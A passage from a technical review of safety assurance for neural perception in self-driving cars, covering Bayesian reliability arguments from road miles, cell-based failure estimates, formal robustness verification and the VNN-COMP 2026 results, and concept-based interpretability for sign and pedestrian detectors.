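With *n* = 19 this is 0.744 / (0.744 + 0.038), or just over 95%. The number of signs depends heavily on the prior belief:

| Prior confidence that the miss rate is at most 1% | Signs needed without a miss |
|---|---|
| 90% | 19 |
| 50% | 72 |
| 10% | 125 |

No number of signs would support a claim stricter than 1%, since the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates.

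Zhao and colleagues apply the same calculation to deaths on the road. If the assessor is 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death are enough to claim that they are at least as safe. With 10% confidence, the figure is 476 million. The stronger belief reduces the requirement by more than 200 million miles from the 275 million in the standard calculation, so it needs correspondingly strong support. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this support could come from a simple backup system, without learned components, that engineers can verify by conventional means. Once people have died, the method also requires more miles than the RAND method. With 43 deaths in the record, a claim that the death rate is 20% below the human rate requires 79 billion miles instead of 5 billion.

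Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, build the method into a safety case. Evidence from the network's development and verification supports the prior belief, and operating data then update it. Their calculation assumes that the network and its pattern of use don't change, and they list justifying both assumptions as an open problem.

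Researchers have extended the method to some changes. Suppose cars with 69 million death-free miles move to a second city or receive new software. If the assessor is certain that the change makes nothing worse, all the miles still count. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the cars need another 19 million miles if the assessor is 99% confident, and another 170 million at 80%. The last figure exceeds the 69 million that sufficed in the first city because the assessor there had a direct belief that the cars met the engineering goal. For the second city, the assessor has only the weaker belief that it is no worse than the first.

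*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a similar result for a change of season. With 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 failure-free driving scenarios in winter replace only about 120 in summer. In the example, the share of adverse scenarios falls from 14% in winter to 9% in summer, which makes the belief reasonable, but the 90% is a judgement and is not calculated from those shares.

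### Failure rates cell by cell

A test set rarely contains each kind of input as often as it occurs in use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, correct for this by dividing the space of possible inputs into small cells:

probability of a wrong answer = Σ (share of use in cell *i*) × (failure rate in cell *i*).

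For example, if 90% of inputs fall in a cell where the network fails 0.1% of the time, and the other 10% fall in a cell where it fails 2% of the time, the overall failure rate is 0.09% + 0.2% = 0.29%.

The first step is to choose a cell size smaller than the shortest distance between two examples with different correct labels, so that everything in a cell should have the same label. The next is to estimate each cell's share of use by fitting a smooth curve to the collected data. To estimate the failure rates, a program generates random inputs within each cell and counts the wrong answers. It then adds up the results and calculates their uncertainty. A mathematical proof about a small region, where one is possible, can replace the random inputs.

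Dong and colleagues first tried the model on three artificial data sets, in which each input is a point in a square:

| Data set | Error on ordinary test data | Average over cells | Average weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge set from Siemens Mobility | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

Weighting raises the first estimate by nearly two-thirds, because many inputs fall near the boundary between the classes, where the network makes most of its mistakes. All three estimates are still lower than the error on ordinary test data. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the networks' robustness, meaning small changes to an input rarely change the answer. But if the data represent real use, as they assume, the test error is a direct estimate of the same probability. For the sparse data, it is almost ten times as high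 as their estimate.

Cells without any data are a likely cause of the gap. They have no labelled inputs, so the model treats the network's majority answer as correct and records almost no failures in cells where the network is consistently wrong. The gap is widest for the sparse data and narrowest for the dense data, which fits this explanation.

The published upper limits also look too low. They equal the estimate plus 1.96 times the figure listed as its variance, but the paper's formula uses the square root of the variance. Unless the variance column contains standard deviations, the 97.5% upper limit for the Siemens set should be about 0.88%, not 0.49%.

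Real images have far too many cells to examine. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the count of numbers. Dong and colleagues studied a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise six kinds of object, such as pipes and a docking cage. They used a second network to compress each image to eight numbers, estimated the pattern of use from these, and tested a random sample of cells. Training the vehicle's network on deliberately disturbed images lowered its estimated failure rate. On a real wheeled robot that recognised five kinds of traffic sign, the same kind of training cut average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and according to the model, so large a loss of accuracy could make the robot less reliable overall. Dong and colleagues proposed human divers and remote operators as the standard of safety for the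 underwater vehicle, but noted a lack of data on how well these people perform.

The model depends on seven assumptions:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Existing data show how far apart the classes are | New data contain more similar examples with different labels |
| The collected data represent real use | Developers usually collect extra examples of rare classes |
| All inputs in a cell have the same correct label | A cell lies across a boundary |
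| The network beats random guessing in every cell | It is consistently wrong in some region |
| All inputs within a cell are equally likely | Changes in lighting follow a pattern of their own |
| The estimates for all cells are independent | Neighbouring cells share a weakness |
| For images, nearly all the uncertainty comes from sampling the cells | The estimates of use or of failure rates are poor |

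### When simulated trials count

By 2020 Waymo had driven 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation, according to Zhao and colleagues. If simulated miles counted as real ones, the RAND target would have been easy to reach. But a million simulated encounters without a failure show only that the car fails in fewer than about three per million encounters of the kinds the simulator can produce. Suppose one real encounter in 1,000 involves something missing from the simulator, such as glare from a wet road, and the car fails in a tenth of these. Its real failure rate is then one in 10,000, more than 30 times the upper limit inferred from simulation.

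Dong and colleagues would accept simulation if the developer can justify its fidelity, it covers enough scenarios, and some real tests confirm its results. A developer might drive the same 50 scenarios on a track and in the simulator and compare the distance at which the car detects each obstacle. Close agreement is evidence that the simulator is accurate for similar scenarios. But even if all 50 comparisons show no difference, the simulator could still differ from the track in almost 6% of such scenarios, at 95% confidence.

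Simulation is most useful for situations that are rare on the road. If another car cuts in dangerously once in 1,000 miles, and the simulated system fails in one cut-in out of 10,000, it should fail this way once in 10 million miles. The developer needs real traffic data to know how often dangerous cut-ins happen. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its own system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

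Operators may also need simulation to decide whether an event on the road was a failure. If a safety monitor brakes and nobody is hurt, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, including how other drivers might have reacted. The result depends on how those drivers are modelled, and Salako and Muhammad's calculations don't include the uncertainty this adds.

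In conservative Bayesian inference, simulated results can strengthen the prior belief without counting as road miles. The assessor then has to decide how much confidence the simulations justify, but millions of miles from a flawed simulator cannot enter the road record.

### What people put into the calculation

A program can do all of this arithmetic and repeat it whenever new data arrive, but people choose the usage profile, the estimate of how often each kind of input will occur. In the two-cell example, reversing the shares of use raises the failure probability from 0.29% to 1.81%, even though the network is unchanged. A developer has to predict the shares before release and can measure them once the system is in use.

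The prior also comes from people. Formal interview methods can help experts turn their opinions into probabilities, and American analysts used them for nuclear risk assessments when data were lacking. Salako and Muhammad point out that these methods make a judgement more transparent and less prone to bias, but do not uncover a single correct probability. They recommend repeating the calculation with each value that experts can defend. If the results fall on both sides of the limit, the assessor still has to decide which value to rely on.

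Somebody must also define what counts as a failure, and sometimes the definition discards useful information. In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2019) studied a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centreline as it taxis. If the limit were one metre, errors of 5 and 95 centimetres would both count as passes, though the second is nearly a failure. They therefore estimate the whole distribution of errors, using a method that allows for correlation between nearby points. Engineers must still decide how large an error the aircraft can tolerate.

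Records that lump different failures together can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose an assessor has reached 95% confidence in a safety monitor, which then fails once. Salako and Muhammad find that if the record doesn't show what kind of failure it was, enough further successes restore the confidence. If it shows that the monitor braked needlessly, no number of successes may be enough. This happens when the assessor has set a minimum only for the total failure rate, because the worst-case prior can then give zero probability to an acceptable monitor ever braking needlessly. Under that prior, one needless stop rules out the possibility that the monitor is acceptable. An assessor can avoid this problem by setting a small minimum rate for each kind of failure, but justifying those minimums requires separate evidence about needless stops and missed dangers.

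## What can be proved mathematically about a network

Unlike a test, a mathematical proof can cover every input in a set, including those no tester would think of. Researchers most often prove that a neural network has local robustness, which means that small changes to a given input don't change the network's decision. An assessor still has to judge whether the software that produced the proof is correct and how relevant the property is to safety.

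### Local robustness, accuracy and safety

Let *f*(*x*) be the network's decision on an input *x*, which is a list of numbers. The network is locally robust at *x* within distance ε if

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ in which each number differs from its counterpart in *x* by at most ε.

Researchers call this set of inputs a ball, although it is shaped like a box. For a colour image, the numbers are the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel, usually on a scale of 255 steps. An ε of 1/255 then lets each one rise or fall by one step. Even an image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. If each can rise, fall or stay the same, the ball contains 3³⁰⁷² images. That number has more than 1,400 digits, so no program could test them all.

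A robust network can be useless. For example, a detector that answers "no person" to every image is robust at every image for any ε. A network can also be right about an image but change its answer when a few pixels get slightly darker. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for image classifiers trained to be provably robust. A classifier trained for an ε of 2/255 was right about 83.5% of the test images, and for 66.0% it was right and a solver also proved it robust. Training the same design for 8/255 reduced these figures to 57.2% and 35.5%.

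Proving that a network is robust does not prove that the system using it is safe. Zhao and colleagues use such proofs to support low-level claims about a network on a given input, and regard them as insufficient for claims about the whole system. Suppose a solver has proved a pedestrian detector robust at 10,000 test images. Each proof covers only images in which every pixel value is within a step or two of the test image's. The next frame from the car's camera is almost certainly not covered by any of the proofs, because two photographs of the same street nearly always differ by more than that at some pixel. The proofs make it more plausible that the detector behaves steadily in general, but they give no failure rate.

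### A proof small enough to do by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)
*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)
*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂

The usual "simple function" inside a unit is max(0, ·), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the car brakes whenever *y* is above 0.5. The input (1, 0.5) gives *y* = 1, so the car brakes. To prove this decision robust for ε = 0.1, an engineer must show that *y* stays above 0.5 for every *x*₁ in [0.9, 1.1] and every *x*₂ in [0.4, 0.6].

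The simplest method computes an interval for each value in the network. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and so does *h*₁. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and so does *h*₂. So *y* must lie between 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4. Since 0.6 exceeds 0.5, the car brakes for every input in the ball.

If the braking threshold were 0.7, this method would fail to prove the decision robust, even though it would be. Both sums are always positive here, so *y* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₂, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The interval calculation gave a lower bound of 0.6 because it used *x*₁ = 0.9 in the first unit and *x*₁ = 1.1 in the second, and no single input has both values. Interval bounds are sound, meaning any statement proved with them is true, but incomplete, meaning some true statements can't be proved with them. A failed proof of this kind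 therefore doesn't show whether the network is robust.

Better methods keep a formula for each unit instead of two numbers. In this example the formulas cancel to 2*x*₂ and give the true range. The formulas stop being exact when a unit's sum can be either negative or positive. If the sum *z* lies between −0.2 and 0.4, the graph of max(0, *z*) bends at *z* = 0. DeepPoly, a widely used method, bounds the graph from above with the straight line (2*z* + 0.4)/3, which is about 0.13 at *z* = 0, where the true value is 0. These errors add up from layer to layer.

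Exact solvers remove the excess by treating the two sides of the bend as separate cases. With 30 such units there can be 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion, so the solvers split only where they need to. They first compute rough bounds, which is quick, then split the problem if the bounds are inconclusive and repeat for each part. They stop when they have proved the property for every part or found a counterexample, an input that violates it. Splitting the input ranges also works. If the engineer cuts the range of *x*₁ into quarters, plain intervals give *y* ≥ 0.75 in each quarter. This proves that *y* > 0.7 but takes four times the computation. Cutting every range is impractical for an image with thousands of inputs, so the solvers split on the units instead.

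An exact solver always reaches an answer if given unlimited time, but in practice engineers set a time limit. When researchers ran a leading solver on 60,000 robustness questions about the classifiers described above and others like them, it left 2,994 unanswered after 1,000 seconds each. Those unanswered questions alone used about 35 days of computing.

### How much the solvers can settle

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an exact solver, and applied it to the aircraft collision-avoidance networks described earlier. Each of those 45 networks has 300 units, takes five numbers about the two aircraft and recommends a turn. A property to prove might be that the network never outputs "no turn needed" when another aircraft is close ahead. The early proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 questions about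 these networks within the limit of 116 seconds per question, and the winner needed less than three seconds for many of them.

Thirteen tools took part in that competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines formula-based bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%, by proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182 with counterexamples. Almost a third of the questions concerned small networks that classify sentences, and the winner settled 91% of the rest. One entrant submitted a deliberately simple tool that searches for a counterexample, computes bounds without splitting, and then stops. It proved 544 properties, so most of the winner's proofs needed more than the basic method.

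The winner's results varied widely with the task:

| Network | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | Rules about which turn to recommend | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | Robustness; the estimate moves the right way and stays in range | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Planning for a power grid | The plan breaks physical limits by no more than a tolerance | 62 | 6 | 1 |
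| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | Robustness to changes in one pixel, several or all | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | Robustness at 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifiers trained to be provably robust | Robustness at 1/255 to 8/255 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| German traffic signs | Robustness to five sizes of change | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Simplified object detector (YOLO) | At least one box still finds the object | 66 | 0 | 6 |

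The difficulty of a proof depends on more than the network's size. VGG-16 has 138 million weights and the vision transformers have fewer than 80,000, but the transformers use operations that are harder to bound, and in some of the VGG-16 questions only a single pixel can change. The percentages also depend on which questions the designers kept. For several benchmarks they removed the cases that a basic method could prove, and for the vision transformers they also removed those where they found a counterexample.

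The traffic-sign row is the least encouraging for a car maker because no tool proved any of its 45 properties. The refutations are still useful because each comes with an altered image that changes the network's answer and that developers can examine. The YOLO network is the closest to the stop-sign detector, but it is a cut-down version that takes 52-by-52-pixel images. Its property is also weaker than the stop-sign requirements because it doesn't limit extra boxes around objects that don't exist.

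*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) deliberately calls such formulas "properties" rather than "specifications". The choice is sensible, because proving every property in the table would not close the specification gap.

### Who checks the checker

An assessor can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A "proved" verdict is harder to check because it doesn't come with an input to test. The solvers are large programs, and some make mistakes. In the 2026 competition, the penalty for a wrong answer was 15 times the reward for a right one. The winner gave one wrong answer, the fourth-placed tool gave 94, and the last-placed tool gave 955, partly because of a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

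These counts include only the errors that came to light. If a tool wrongly reports a proof, the organisers notice only when somebody has a counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool in tenth place reported proofs for all 200 questions, whereas the winner reported 123. The tenth-placed tool's proofs may all be correct, but the designers had removed every case with a known counterexample, so a program that always answered "proved" would have earned the same score. To guard against this, one benchmark turns logic puzzles with known answers into networks, and another hides counterexamples where the usual searches miss them. The winner's one error was on the benchmark with hidden counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every solver to output a proof that a separate program can check.

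Even a correct solver may prove a property that the running software lacks, because most solvers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing techniques therefore cannot certify that the software is free of faults, and provides 912 test problems in ordinary C code, with networks of up to 170,000 weights. A proof about the laboratory version of the stop-sign detector doesn't necessarily cover the version in the car, whose weights are stored with fewer digits.

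Researchers have begun to automate checks of the solvers' own mathematics. A solver applies a rule to each kind of unit, such as the straight line (2*z* + 0.4)/3 for the bend. If a programmer left out the constant and wrote 2*z*/3, the supposed upper limit at *z* = 0.4 would be 0.27, below the unit's actual output of 0.4, and the solver could "prove" false statements. Experts normally rule out such errors with long proofs on paper. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents ProveSound, a tool that replaces these proofs. A developer writes the rules in a small language called ConstraintFlow, where the whole of DeepPoly takes about 20 lines. ProveSound then either proves that each rule is sound or finds the bug. Its proofs hold for networks with any number of layers, because it checks each rule on a symbolic network that represents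 every piece of network the rule could apply to.

ProveSound checks the rules but not the thousands of lines of code that implement them. A second tool, Neuton, generates that code from the same short description. In *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) prove that the translation preserves the meaning of the rules. They generated eight verifiers and ran them on 32 networks. Four used established methods, and their generated code was about as fast as hand-tuned libraries. Two used methods that had been described but never run, and two used new methods. One of the new methods, SkipPoly, matched DeepPoly's precision on all 32 networks and was at least as fast on half of them. Together the two tools leave much less for a human to check, but an assessor must still trust the general-purpose logic solver that ProveSound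 uses, Neuton's implementation of the translation, and the computer's rounding.

### Fog is not a ball of pixels

The main objection to local robustness is that the ball contains the wrong images. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, point out that a slight turn of the camera can change every pixel. If the edge of a white sign shifts across one pixel and exposes the dark hedge behind it, that pixel's brightness might fall from 230 to 60. A ball that includes the shifted image then needs an ε of at least 170 steps. But 85 steps are enough to turn both the sign and the hedge the same grey, so the ball also contains images with no visible sign, and no detector should give the same answer for all of them. With an ε of 2 steps the proof may succeed, but it is of little use because it doesn't cover a turned camera,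 fog or a pedestrian who turns their head.

The objection is weaker for deliberate attacks, since an attacker who can alter pixels may well make many tiny changes. To address it for natural changes, researchers have built different sets of images. They vary a physical quantity, such as an angle or a distance, and calculate which images result, rather than letting each pixel vary freely.

One of the competition's benchmarks uses camera movement in rooms. The winner settled 99 of its 100 questions, 93 of them with proofs, but the movements are tiny. The listed examples are 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees. The benchmark also records only the highest and lowest value that each pixel takes during the movement, and lets each pixel vary independently within that range. The resulting set includes many images that no camera position would produce, which makes the property harder to prove than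 it needs to be.

Estornell and colleagues keep the link between the pixels. They divide a scene into its moving parts and describe how each part turns or shifts. For a double pendulum whose upper arm is at 45 to 50 degrees and whose lower arm is at 10 to 13, they calculate two linear formulas for each pixel, one that stays below its brightness and one that stays above it at every angle in those ranges. They layer the parts back into a complete picture with bounds on every pixel, which they pass to the network. Their examples are three standard toy problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The bounds are rigorous because the researchers know exactly how the simulator draws the picture, but nobody has an equally exact description of how a street looks.

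### Proving that the car stops

A proof about one image also leaves out what the car does next. A network may misjudge a distance in one frame and correct itself in the next, or it may be robust in every frame and still brake too late. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) contrasts the many methods that analyse a network in isolation with research on whole systems, which for camera images has dealt mainly with runway landings and lane tracking. The goal of such research is to prove a statement like "from every starting distance and speed in this range, the car stops before the obstacle", which is almost a claim from a safety case.

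To prove that a camera-based braking system is safe, engineers need to analyse a loop: the car's state determines the image, the image determines the braking, and the braking determines the next state. They have equations for the car's motion and they know the network's weights, but they have no formula for the image the camera will produce in a given state. Most researchers therefore replace the camera with a second network, trained to generate the image for each state. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a model that generates exactly one image per state. This simplifies the proof, but the model cannot represent the same road at both noon and dusk.

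Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, add a few inputs with a physical meaning, such as the lighting, each with its own range. They divide the possible starting states into cells and treat each cell as follows:

1. Simulate many starts and lighting conditions from the cell. If any run ends in an unsafe state, mark the whole cell unsafe.
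2. Otherwise, calculate bounds on the images, then on the braking, then on the next state, and repeat until the end of the run.
3. If the bounds are too loose, split the problem into smaller parts and try again.
4. For the parts that remain, bound several time steps in one calculation, because errors build up from step to step. If each step widened the range by 10%, 50 steps would widen it 117-fold.
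5. Work backwards from the unsafe states, and try to show that the car cannot reach them from where the forward bounds leave it.

They tested the procedure on an emergency-braking problem in which the best earlier verifier had left 38% of the starting states undecided. Using the same camera model as that verifier, they decided all of them. On a colour version, which had no published results, they decided over 80% with their own camera model. The decided states include cells that the simulations showed to be unsafe, so neither figure is the share of states from which the car stops safely. The proof allows for lighting that jumps anywhere within its range from one step to the next, which real lighting rarely does, so this assumption is cautious.

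The guarantee applies to the real car only as far as the camera model is accurate. Akinwande and colleagues' model reproduced images kept out of its training better than earlier models with up to 130 times as many weights. But those images came from a simulator, so the test doesn't show how well the model would match a real camera. Even a close match isn't enough for a strict proof, because a real frame will hardly ever match a generated one in every pixel. An engineer could allow for the difference by adding a small ball of pixel changes around each generated image. This would give local robustness a clear purpose, and ε would be derived from the model's measured errors.

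## Evidence in terms that people can read

An assessor may know a network's failure rate, and have proofs about its behaviour near some inputs, without knowing what in an image it responds to. This matters because a network can be right for a reason that holds only in its developers' data. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) created such a case on purpose in *Attack logics, not outputs*. They pasted small coloured rectangles into photographs of German traffic signs, so that the rectangle gave away the kind of sign, and trained five networks on the result. On the original data, a vision transformer had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, at most 1) of 0.13, while the same design trained on ordinary photographs scored 0.92. Another network scored 0.99 despite being trained with the rectangles. If the test images had contained the rectangles too, both networks could have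 scored well, and the assessor could not have told them apart.

Real shortcuts are harder to notice. If the shuttle's developers photographed mostly colleagues in high-visibility vests, their network may have learned to find vests.

People can look for such shortcuts in three ways. With interpretability by design, developers build the network so that its decision depends on an intermediate step people can read. With explanation after training, they leave the network unchanged and use a separate tool to describe it. A saliency map, for example, marks the pixels to which the answer is most sensitive, though a bright patch over a stop sign doesn't show whether the colour, the shape or the lettering mattered. Mechanistic interpretability involves analysing the network's internal computation and changing parts of it to see how the output changes.

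### Naming the concepts before training

A concept bottleneck model is interpretable by design. It consists of two networks in sequence. The first turns an image into a list of answers about concepts that people have named, such as "red border". The second makes the decision from this list alone.

Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*, built a GSN safety case around such a model. Its job is to recognise roadworks signs, so that the car can hand control back to the driver before a construction zone. The dangerous error is to miss one. The public data set they used has 43 kinds of German sign, which the team described with 43 concepts in five groups: main colour, border colour, shape, number and symbol. For an ordinary network, they could set limits only on how many roadworks signs it finds and how many of its detections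 are correct. The concepts allow four more requirements:

| Concept | Requirement, tested on images of roadworks signs |
|---|---|
| White main colour | The model reports it in at least a share θ of the images |
| Red border | The same |
| Triangular shape | The same |
| Construction-site symbol | The same |

The paper leaves θ open, so somebody has to choose it. The choice needs to be stricter than it might seem, because misses can add up across concepts. If each of the four concepts is missing from 1% of the sign images, and the misses fall on different images, 4% of the images lack at least one concept.

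*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, the 2023 paper mentioned earlier, provides the top of the argument. It divides the main claim into five, each stating that the developers have dealt with weaknesses in one area: the specification, the data, the design, the measured performance or the operation of the network. Costa de Araujo and colleagues use concepts to support all of these except the claim about data. The list of concepts describes each sign, the middle layer lets people inspect the design, the four requirements add test results, and a set of rules checks the concepts while the car is driving. One rule is that every sign has exactly one main colour.

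Making the model readable reduced its accuracy. Over 50 training runs, the concept model classified 97.3% of the test images correctly on average, compared with 99.1% for an ordinary network of the same design, so it made nearly three times as many errors. The best concept model missed a single roadworks sign, which the best ordinary network recognised.

Costa de Araujo and colleagues show that in that one case the model reported white, red border and triangular but not the construction symbol, and concluded that the sign meant "yield". An engineer learns more from this than from knowing only that the model was wrong. But the runtime rules can only detect descriptions that fit no real sign, and they would not have caught this error because a white triangle with a red border and no symbol is a real sign. In another case, the model took a blurred snow warning for a "keep right" sign and got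 seven concepts wrong, yet the result satisfies every rule. The rules do catch a case in which the model reported no colour and no shape for a priority-road sign.

The team also proposes measuring an error's severity by the number of wrong concepts. The missed roadworks sign involves only one, so it would rank as the mildest possible error, although it is the one that matters most for safety.

For one model, they compared the concepts with the decisions on all 12,630 test images:

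| | All concepts right | At least one concept wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sign right | 12,288 | 57 |
| Sign wrong | 0 | 285 |

The zero is weaker evidence that the model is coherent than the team takes it to be. They assigned concepts to each kind of sign rather than to each photograph, so every roadworks image has the same list of concepts. The second network only has to learn which of 43 lists goes with which sign.

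The same labelling makes it hard to know what the first network responds to. It could recognise a roadworks sign as a whole and then switch on the four outputs that always go together. Both errors above fit this explanation, since the network reported exactly the concepts of a yield sign and a keep-right sign. Other errors don't fit it. For example, the network reported a red border on an end-of-speed-limit sign, which has none. Costa de Araujo and colleagues acknowledge that correlated concepts are a problem and that the first network is still a black box. A direct test would be to paint over the construction symbol and see whether its output switches off while the other three stay on.

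Pedestrians are harder to describe than signs. *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, a thesis Feifel defended in December 2025, uses body parts as the concepts. Each body part has a reference vector inside the network. Training pulls the internal features of heads, for example, towards the head vector and pushes all other features away from it. The network reports a head where the squared distance to that vector is small. Feifel argues that this gives the network components with separate responsibilities, to which engineers can trace requirements. If so, it would restore a little of the traceability that DO-178C requires and training removes.

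### Finding concepts in a network that already exists

Most developers already have a trained detector and don't want to replace it. Concept embedding analysis looks for concepts inside it. The developers take a few labelled images of heads, for example, run them through the network and record the output of one layer. At each position *p* in the image, this output is a list of numbers *a*(*p*). They then fit a small model,

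head(*p*) = σ(*w* · *a*(*p*) + *b*),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights *w* are a direction in the layer that corresponds to "head". The detector itself stays unchanged.

With several such directions, engineers can check rules that relate concepts to each other. *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks* (Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid, 2022) uses the rule "heads and limbs belong to a person". If the layer encodes an arm at some position and the detector reports no person nearby, the network has probably missed somebody, perhaps because a parked car hides the rest of the body. Once the directions exist, this check needs no labelled images, so it can run in the car. The paper reports that this single rule uncovered a substantial share of two modern detectors' errors.

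Somebody still has to decide when a rule is broken, because the outputs are degrees and not yes or no. Suppose the value for "arm" is 0.8 and the value for "person nearby" is 0.3. Schwalbe and colleagues consider ordinary logic and three kinds of fuzzy logic, which calculate with degrees of truth:

| Logic | How far "arm implies person" is true | Strength of the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with a cut-off at 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
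| Gödel: max(1 − 0.8, 0.3) | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Product: 1 − 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Łukasiewicz: min(1, 1 − 0.8 + 0.3) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the engineers set the alarm to go off at 0.6, it does so under the first two and stays silent under the others.

The rule can also raise false alarms and miss real errors. A statue has a head and limbs, so the alarm may go off even when the detector correctly doesn't label it a person. And if the detector misses a person and the network has no trace of the person's arm either, the alarm doesn't go off, because the check depends on the same layers as the detector.

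Rules are hard to use as evidence because "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. A network that never registers "octagonal" therefore satisfies the rule "red and octagonal implies stop sign" on every image. Dankworth and colleagues found that networks can comply well with rules while relying on a shortcut, so they did not use compliance as their main measure. An assessor who receives a compliance figure of 99% should ask how often the first half of the rule was true.

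Dankworth and colleagues used rules differently. They searched for tiny changes to an image that make the network break a rule, then retrained the network on the changed images. This raised the F1 score on the original data from 0.13 to 0.94 for the transformer that had learned the rectangles. Retraining on ordinary attacks, which only try to change the answer, raised it to 0.93, so most of the gain did not come from the concepts. The network retrained on rules did worse against new ordinary attacks, scoring 0.68 compared with 0.89 for the network retrained on ordinary attacks.

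In a safety case, such results would support claims about the network's internal logic. Schwalbe's doctoral thesis, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (2022), treats faulty logic as a third type of error, alongside poor generalisation and poor robustness, and finds that assessors lack quantitative methods for it.

### Properties written in words

Concept embedding analysis needs labelled examples of every concept. A vision-language model can replace them. CLIP, the best-known one, learned from a huge number of pictures with captions. It turns a picture and a text into two vectors, which point in similar directions if the text fits the picture. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, use it to read another network:

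1. They write several captions for a concept, such as "a photo of a metallic object", and average CLIP's vectors for them.
2. They fit a linear map that turns the other network's internal vector for an image into CLIP's vector for the same image.
3. They compare the mapped vector with two concepts. "Wheels > ears" is true if it points more towards wheels.
4. They state a property, such as "if the network answers *truck*, then wheels > ears".

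They tested this on an image classifier with ten classes, such as trucks and frogs, that classified 96.7% of its test images correctly. The data set had labels for 18 concepts, and a concept counted as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it. Trucks have six relevant concepts and twelve irrelevant ones, and pairing each relevant concept with each irrelevant one gives 72 comparisons that ought to hold. There were 522 comparisons across all ten classes.

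Before attempting any proofs, Mangal and colleagues measured how often the comparisons held on test images. For trucks, the rates were consistently high except where the relevant concept was "text". The test can't show whether CLIP represents text badly or whether "text" was a poor choice of concept for trucks.

Next, Mangal and colleagues tried to prove the properties for whole regions of internal vectors. Because the last layer and the map are both linear, a solver could search for a counterexample in a few seconds at most. Choosing the region was the difficult part. They first tried a box that spans the lowest to the highest value of each number over all images that the network classified as trucks. That box also contains many vectors that no real image would produce, and the properties failed there. Smaller boxes did better, but two of the eleven boxes for trucks satisfied every property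 only because each contained a single image, so proving the properties there amounted to testing one image. They conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, much like proofs of local robustness.

The translation can also blur distinctions that matter. Dankworth and colleagues object that CLIP is imprecise about terms for things that look alike, such as "circle" and "octagon", which a stop-sign detector must tell apart. The map accounted for only about 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors.

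In a follow-up study, *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) use CLIP for the more modest task of locating faults. If the network misclassifies an image but CLIP can identify the right class from the network's internal vector, the early layers worked correctly and the last layer made the mistake. The last layer was at fault in about 60% of ordinary errors, but in only about 10% of those caused by deliberate attacks. They also compare the concepts in each new image with the usual patterns for correct and incorrect answers, and flag suspicious cases with about 80% accuracy. That is useful for debugging but weak as a safeguard. If the 80% applies equally to right and wrong answers, and the classifier errs on 33 images in 1,000, the monitor would flag about 26 of the errors and about 193 correct answers.

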